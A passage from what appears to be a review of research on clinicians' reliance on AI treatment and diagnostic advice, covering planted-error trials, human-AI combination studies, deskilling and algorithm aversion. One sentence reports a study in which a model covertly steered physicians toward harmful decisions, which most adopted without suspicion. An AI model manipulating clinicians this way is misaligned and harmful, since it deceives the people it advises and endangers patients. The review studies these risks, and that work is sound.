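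Most studies also measure reliance as if it stayed the same over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool. They propose measuring four effects. The global effect is the difference between people who have had the tool for every decision and people who have never had it. The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and first-time users. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, which shows whether users' own skills have declined.

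Suppose that six months into a trial, a tool raises the share of good decisions by 8 percentage points among doctors who have just started using it, but by only 3 points among those who have had it throughout. The immediate effect is 8 points and the habituation effect is −5, so the global effect is 3. A trial that gave each doctor the tool for a single afternoon would measure the immediate effect but not the later decline.

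Both reliance rates require an answer key, which is their biggest limitation. Some researchers supply one by planting errors in the advice. In sepsis, experts can at least agree that some treatments are better than others, though the standard is hard to meet. In the complex cases that Sivaraman and colleagues gave to doctors in late 2025, those working without advice chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time. For the man with prostate cancer, there is no answer key because the right choice depends on his preferences. If researchers used the model's recommendation as the key, they would record under-reliance whenever a man turned down recommended surgery to protect his sex life.

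### People with AI compared with AI alone

If the aim is accuracy, a natural way to test whether a person adds anything is to compare the person and AI together against the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine results from very different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

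When people outperformed the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns, using AIs of equal accuracy on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

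Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but later medical studies have found a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial described by the University of Virginia, doctors using ChatGPT scored 76.3% on diagnosis, compared with 73.7% for those using conventional resources and over 92% for ChatGPT alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises the trials that followed. In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 managed cases better than those without it, though more slowly, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors using AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

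Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, studied treatment plans as well as diagnosis. They took 100 cases based on doctors' real questions to specialists, and had experts rate thousands of possible actions by whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Then 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for some of the cases, with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below the leading models alone. Doctors who used the AI had fewer than two exchanges with it per case on average, and they often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's, because the doctors had included useful actions that the AI had missed.

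Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The automated grader counted every appropriate action missing from a plan as an omission, and many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up. Doctors tend to write short notes, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out, and may not write down what they would do anyway. In that study, nine primary care doctors used only some of an AI's suggestions, and their plans followed guidelines more closely as a result. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models recommend more tests and referrals than treating doctors do, at higher projected cost, and that clinicians' plans are more practical. A doctor who leaves out a suggestion may have overlooked it, or may have a reason, such as knowing that the patient cannot afford another day off work.

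UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. This fits Wu's finding that doctors and AI make different mistakes. The difficulty seems to be combining their answers well.

### Does overriding the model help?

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is based on Vaccaro's analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.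 One explanation they offer is that people, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Another is that doctors who lean on AI may lose the skills needed to catch its errors. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030.

Overriding a model improves results only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in 20. If she corrects 8 of its 10 errors but replaces 12 right answers with wrong ones, 86 patients get the right treatment, four fewer than if she had always followed the model. If she overrides it in only 6 cases, correcting 5 errors and introducing one, 94 patients do. A doctor who is less accurate than the model overall can therefore still improve on it if she knows when to step in. The evidence so far suggests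 that doctors often don't, and as models improve, doctors will have fewer errors to find among more right answers.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest in the conclusion, because Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but researchers with no such stake have also found the pattern they describe.

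The American Medical Association rejected the argument. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He was appealing to what patients would accept, which does not address the evidence on accuracy.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a hospital doctor who worked on Wu's study, makes a better objection, which is that doing better on measurable tasks does not always lead to better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often as without it. The trial shows why a higher score on written cases is not enough to establish that patients would be better off, though it does not directly contradict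 a claim about AI working alone, because it tested AI as an aid.

Ranji adds that quality measures often leave out things patients care about. This matters most for preference-sensitive decisions. Wu's experts rated only medical harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance researchers had measured. Suppose the model recommends surgery for the man with prostate cancer, and his urologist overrides it because he has told her he would accept a higher risk of the cancer spreading. Her override is not an error that a more accurate model would have avoided, because the model's recommendation served a different goal from his.

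But this argument supports the patient's right to decide much more than the doctor's right to override the model. If good data put the risk of spread at 9.4% and the urologist says it is 20% based on her experience, she gives the patient worse information for making a choice that reflects his values. The case against overriding is even stronger for the sepsis doctor, whose patient mostly wants to survive, once the model has been shown to work on real patients.

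### Judging advice without an answer key

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to judge whether it is reasonable to rely on a recommendation when nobody can check it against a right answer. They test how widely the recommendation holds by putting variations of the same question to a language model. Their method covers choices between two options and has four tiers of tests.

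Suppose a man asks a model whether surveillance or surgery is better for someone with his diagnosis, and it recommends surgery. The first tier repeats the question word for word to see whether the answer changes. The second changes only the presentation, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. If the recommendation changes in either tier, it has "no warrant". The third tier makes the question more specific, perhaps by adding that the man cares a great deal about his sex life. If the model then recommends surveillance, its original recommendation has only "conditional warrant". The fourth tier moves to broader or related situations, such as men with a different grade of tumour. A recommendation that changes only in this tier has "basic warrant", and one that never changes has "strong warrant".

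Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 everyday questions and seven models. Depending on the model, between 25 and 81 of the recommendations had no warrant. One question was whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one. Two models gave answers to it with a stated confidence of 100%, but failed the first two tiers. For six of the seven models, people tended to agree on the recommendations with stronger warrant. Experts had sorted 40 further questions into the four categories beforehand, and the models' results matched the experts' category between 30% and 60% of the time.

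The method tests consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything it recommends. Agreement among people is also an imperfect check, because popular opinions can be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc did not test medical decisions, or whether people decide better when they see the results.

For a preference-sensitive decision, conditional warrant may be the most useful result because it identifies what the recommendation depends on. If the advice changes when the question mentions the man's sex life, his urologist knows to ask him about that before either of them relies on the advice.

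## Do clinicians notice when treatment advice is wrong?

Researchers test how often clinicians notice bad advice by planting errors in it and counting how many reach the final decision. The results vary widely, from radiologists who accepted most of the planted errors to intensive care doctors who stopped more than four in five. The difference seems to depend largely on how obvious the errors were.

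### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an early study of treatment advice, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The clinicians chose without advice in five scenarios. In twelve others, they saw five drugs, with the top one presented as a machine-learning model's recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and in a third of these scenarios the top drug was a poor choice. One example was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

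| | Average score (0 to 1) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Right recommendation | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 | 3.62 |

Wrong recommendations significantly lowered the clinicians' scores, while the small gain from right ones could have been due to chance. The clinicians were about equally confident in all three conditions. They rated the wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than the right ones (3.40 out of 5, compared with 3.52), so they may have had some doubts, but not enough to prevent the drop in their scores.

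Taken at face value, the results imply that a right recommendation added 0.027 to a clinician's score and a wrong one subtracted 0.058. At those rates, a model has to be right more than about 68% of the time to raise the average score. The recommendations in the study were right two-thirds of the time, and clinicians who saw them scored 0.356 on average, almost exactly what they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always chosen the top recommended drug.

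Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning agreed with the recommendation less often, but they also tended to be less accurate and more confident. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it agreed 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

Experienced prescribers scored only 0.357 when working alone. They may have chosen badly, or the specialists' scoring may have been too strict for a decision with several reasonable answers. The cases described symptoms, other illnesses and a drug that had already failed, but not which side effects the patient would most like to avoid. A real patient might choose between two suitable antidepressants on that basis.

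### Labels the doctors could have disproved

Unlike the clinicians in Jacobs's study, the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) saw right after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. The doctors read in the instructions that an AI had classified each patient's sensitivity to a new drug as high or low. They then decided whether to give each patient the drug.

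The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other doctors, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

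| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors gave the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low" label. Six or seven of those untreated patients stayed ill but would have recovered with the drug. In the second experiment, doctors rated a useless drug as moderately effective for one group and more effective for the other.

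The doctors' own choices helped to make the labels look true. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. The expected number of recoveries in each group was therefore

"high" patients: 27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 = 19.5

"low" patients: 17 × 0.7 + 13 × 0.2 = 14.5

More "high" patients got better because the doctor had treated more of them, but if she noticed the difference, she would naturally conclude that the AI had been right about them.

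To test the label, she needed to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. But she left only about three "high" patients untreated. If each had a 20% chance of recovering, the chance that all three stayed ill was about even (0.8³ = 0.51), and the drug would then look responsible for every recovery in the group. She could have avoided this by leaving more "high" patients untreated, but the label gave her a reason to treat them.

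This cannot explain everything, because in the second experiment the average doctor treated about 11 "low" patients and left 19 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. That was enough evidence to suspect that the drug did nothing for "low" patients, yet the average rating was 47. In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported how often people got better after taking the drug and ignored how often they got better without it. Doctors who gave the useless drug to more patients also tended to rate it higher, especially for the "low" group, though the correlation doesn't show whether the treatment led to the belief or the other way round.

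Real doctors get worse feedback than this. A sepsis doctor who follows the model for almost every patient sees few similar patients treated differently, and she waits days to learn who survived.

Vinas and colleagues discuss a reasonable defence of the doctors. It made sense to trust the labels at first, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. Their ratings after 60 patients are harder to justify, although keeping track of four recovery rates at once is difficult. The researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, in a version of the study that did not attribute the labels to an AI, so a confident label from any source might have had much the same effect.

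In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, with wrong AI advice in 11 of them. The researchers told participants after each case whether the AI had been right, so no one had to infer this from recoveries. Participants won points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost points otherwise. They accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones.

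Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so some of them probably accepted advice they doubted. Trust fell by only about half a point from the first case to the last, although more than half of the advice was wrong. Most participants were nurses, and the study did not aim to test their ability to diagnose, so physicians might well reject more of the errors.

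### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Clinicians might catch more errors if they were taught how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT along with their usual resources. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the doctors access to unaltered suggestions. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

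Doctors who saw unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and doctors who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because the researchers altered only half of the second group's suggestions, the effect in those cases was probably about twice the average effect.

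Some of the errors were obvious. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes the case of a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and it was justified with an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the doctors' case notes.

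Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a senior colleague will also tend to do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial cannot settle this, because both groups received their suggestions from an AI. Settling it would require a group of doctors who saw the same wrong suggestions but believed a human specialist had written them. If those doctors did better than the ones who believed the suggestions came from ChatGPT, some of the harm would come from the AI label. If they did equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

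A further group with no suggestions would show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than working alone. If they would have scored 73% unaided, the unaltered suggestions would have helped by about 12 points and the flawed set would have done no harm overall. Jacobs and colleagues did include unaided decisions, so their study can separate the benefit of right recommendations from the harm of wrong ones. Clinicians scored 0.085 points lower with wrong recommendations than with right ones, and most of that gap was harm, since 0.058 of it lay below what they scored alone.

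The limited evidence about the AI label favours the objection. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports another experiment, in which doctors adopted advice at nearly the same rate under either label.

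Even so, the objection is about the cause of the harm and doesn't change its size. A patient with myasthenia gravis whose doctor believes she has ALS faces the same harm whether an AI or a colleague suggested the diagnosis. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust a fluent AI for the same reasons they trust a fluent colleague, a course on weaknesses specific to AI may not help much. The trial leaves that open too because, as Sánchez points out, everyone in it had taken the course. Qazi's group has since tested behavioural nudges on 72 doctors trained in AI, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

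### A simulated intensive care ward

The best results come from a more realistic setting. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, set up a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients with sepsis. The doctors assessed each patient, chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, and only then saw the doses an AI supposedly recommended. They could change their own doses, and finally said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's recommended doses automatically.

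Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with doses far too high or far too low. One was a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which a doctor asked for a senior or second opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that a senior doctor would usually have rejected such advice, but no senior doctor took part in those decisions, so 83% is the more cautious estimate of how often doctors stopped the errors themselves.

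A doctor could stop the machine from giving its recommended dose and still move her own dose towards it. The doctors' weight of advice, the share of the gap between their original dose and the recommended one that they closed, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the unsafe doses were so extreme, closing the same share of the gap could mean a large change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, though fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. The doctors who moved their doses most tended to be the ones who asked for help.

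The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They probably recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, without trying to find out what had gone wrong.

The nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about one of the two unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted a recommendation they had meant to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward. A consultant or a friend might be more persuasive than a stranger with a script. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the tool's limits could have protected the two doctors.

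### What makes an error easy to catch

| Study | Wrong advice | Did clinicians decide first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | An unsuitable antidepressant | No | Scores fell from 0.357 alone to 0.299 |
| Vinas and colleagues | False labels on patients with an unknown disease | No | Doctors treated one group much less often |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses and recommendations | No | Clinicians rejected 50% of wrong advice |
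| Qazi and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses, in three of six cases | Their choice | 73.3%, compared with 84.9% with sound advice |
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses | Yes | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe advice |

These results are not measured on the same scale, but the most likely reason for Festor's better figure is that the errors were so large. The researchers chose doses that most specialists would consider inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this could make doctors look better at stopping errors than they are. Intensive care doctors also have a rough idea of a normal dose to compare the advice with, whereas nobody knows what a normal response to treatment for Lyndsay syndrome is.

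Plausible errors are much harder to catch. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Doctors also find a wrong answer more convincing when evidence appears to support it. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who were right at first gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no support for it.

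Deciding first may have helped the intensive care doctors by giving them a dose to compare with the AI's. Trainee GPs in Germany say they do the same with language models. One told interviewers in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But Chanda's doctors also answered first, and they still abandoned more than a third of their correct answers when the model gave a different one. Forming a view first is evidently not enough when the wrong advice looks credible. None of these studies compared doctors who decided first with doctors who did not, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

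Festor's ward was realistic, so its result is more relevant to hospitals than an online questionnaire's would be. But the doctors' job was made easier by having no time pressure and no other patients to worry about. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on real patients. A third of its recommendations were dangerous. A hospital would not buy a tool that gave dangerous advice so often, so its doctors would see errors less often and have less reason to look for them.

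If errors were rarer, most of the recommendations that doctors stopped would also be safe ones. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe and that doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of those 287 objections would be sensible differences of opinion, but a busy ward would probably press its doctors to object less often, and more unsafe advice would then get through.

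The urologist would surely object to a glaring error, such as the software recommending surgery for a man too frail to survive the anaesthetic. He is much less likely to notice a plausible error, such as an underestimate of this particular patient's risk of leaking urine.

### Missing alerts and poor models

Clinicians can also miss a problem because the AI doesn't flag it. In a study that Sánchez summarises, ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of errors, but it compared the same readers under both conditions.

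A sepsis alert can fail in the same way. After hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic alert, researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor could not easily have discovered this on her own, because she sees the alerts one patient at a time. She might notice a mistake about one patient, but someone has to compare thousands of records to find out that the alert is usually wrong. Hospitals therefore can't rely on individual doctors to notice a poor model.

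### When there is no error to notice

Advice can also change treatment without being wrong. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long field experiment in which researchers randomly offered some patients access to a chatbot before a medical appointment. The chatbot tended to steer them away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and their doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Spending on medication fell and spending on tests rose modestly, but total spending did not change.

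Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot before their visit. If access affected only the patients who used it, the effect on them was about six times the average across everyone with access. The doctors may not have known that a chatbot had influenced the conversation, and they had no particular reason to resist, because ordering a test before prescribing and prescribing without one are both often good medicine.

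Researchers would find it difficult to study this kind of influence by planting errors, because neither option is an error. It is also the kind most likely to affect the man with prostate cancer. A model that slightly favours surgery could change the treatment of many men like him without making a recommendation that a urologist would call wrong.

A model could also steer doctors on purpose. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly had a model push physicians toward harmful decisions. Most of the physicians made such decisions, and hardly any suspected that the model was steering them.

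### Losing the skill to notice

A doctor who relies on a model for months may become worse at doing the task without it, which researchers call deskilling. She would then also be worse at catching the model's mistakes. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of examinations with the tool and 40.4% without it.

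As Sánchez recounts, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a tool. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

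The study does not establish that the doctors lost skill. Patients examined without AI after the tool became available might have been different from those examined before, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received it. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention without the prompts, which would be easier to reverse. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade.

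Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured the effect directly. The search covered diagnosis and screening, and looking for growths is different from choosing a treatment, so it doesn't show whether a sepsis doctor would become worse at choosing doses. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen doctors a dosing model for six months, then switching it off and measuring what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Including wrong advice in some of the test cases would make the trial more informative.

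## Do people give a machine's advice more weight than a human's?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong advice misleads doctors whoever it comes from. If they are right, an AI recommendation displaces a doctor's judgement much as a confident colleague's opinion does. But if people give advice extra weight because a machine produced it, labelling it "AI" on the screen also helps to displace the doctor's judgement.

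Psychologists have found evidence that people sometimes prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, which is called algorithm aversion. They have also found evidence of algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

The classic evidence of aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They could earn up to $10 for accurate predictions, but first they had to choose whether to be paid for their own predictions or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others made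 15 predictions themselves, either alone or alongside the model, or had no practice.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' real results, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions. Yet people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered their confidence in it, but seeing a person make larger mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in the person. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In another of the studies, people with no practice expected the model to get 30 of 50 rankings exactly right, but it got 6.

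Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that the answer was probably 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some read that this figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. Logg and colleagues then measured each group's average weight of advice.

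| Task | Advice from "an algorithm" | Advice from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether someone would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

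The findings known as "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen any predictions also chose the model more often than the human. The aversion appeared after people had seen the model make mistakes, and Logg's participants never learned how the algorithm had performed.

The studies also offered different alternatives to the algorithm. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose between the model and themselves, and people tend to overrate their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues offered people that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened. This cannot fully explain the difference, because in one of Dietvorst's studies people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's mistakes still put them off. Dietvorst's participants also had to rely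 entirely on one source for all ten predictions, whereas Logg's could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites another suggestion that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others but resist them when deciding for themselves. This fits the dating task reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the weight task, since guessing a stranger's weight is hardly making a decision for them.

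For medicine, the most important difference may be that Logg's human advisers were amateurs, while a patient is usually comparing a machine with a trained doctor. In an earlier experiment by Promberger and Baron, cited by Logg and colleagues, people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. The recipient's expertise matters too. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

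### Would patients choose a computer?

In ten experiments published in 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people generally preferred a human medical provider to an equally competent computer, partly because they feared the computer would overlook what was unique about them. Their reluctance to use the computer disappeared when it only supported a human's decision, as decision-support models do.

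*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined the three experiments that varied the providers' accuracy. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. When the first provider was a human and the second a more accurate computer, average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so people leaned towards the computer. They leaned further towards the second provider when it was a more accurate human. Being a computer therefore counted against a provider, but the effect of accuracy was two to three times as large.

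Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They see reluctance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance. The two sides hardly disagree about what people chose. A study described in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now* also found that American adults were more willing to choose medical AI when it performed better and when a clinician was present.

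### Doses from colleagues and doses from an AI

Nagendran and colleagues tested a situation closer to the sepsis doctor's. They asked 86 intensive care doctors, with a median of 11 years' experience, to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the dose recommended by the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. The researchers compared the doses prescribed for the same patient across conditions.

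| Information added to the case | Shift in fluid, ml/h | Shift in vasopressor, micrograms/kg/min |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI's dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The p-values show how likely chance alone would be to produce results at least this large if the added information had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the AI's doses had a statistically significant effect on prescriptions, but the colleagues' doses did not. A shift of 70 ml/h could be due to chance because the researchers counted changes in either direction. Ordinary differences between doctors would therefore produce some shift even if everyone ignored the advice.

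The study does not establish that doctors listen to an AI more than to their colleagues, because the AI's doses differed from the colleagues' doses. Suppose a doctor would give 100 ml/h on her own, her colleagues gave 120, and the AI recommends 300. If she moves halfway towards whichever dose she sees, she adds 10 ml/h after seeing her colleagues' dose and 100 ml/h after seeing the AI's. The AI appears ten times as influential, even though she gave both the same weight. Something like this could easily have happened in the study, since doctors tend to prescribe much as other doctors do. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of advice differed in size and are not directly comparable.

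The advice also differed in form, since the doctors saw a single dose from the AI but a range of doses from colleagues, which showed that the experts disagreed. Finding that one effect is statistically significant and the other is not does not establish that the two effects differ. The 20 ml/h gap between them is small compared with the standard deviations of the shifts in dose, which were 60 to 86 ml/h.

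Doctors in the study were unenthusiastic about using an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, even though the AI had just changed what they prescribed. Asked how likely they were to use one, doctors in training gave an average of 2.55 out of 5 and consultants 2.16. Doctors with a more favourable attitude to AI did not prescribe significantly closer to its recommendations than sceptical doctors did.

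### The same advice under two labels

To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only the label. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor examined eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but some doctors were told they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

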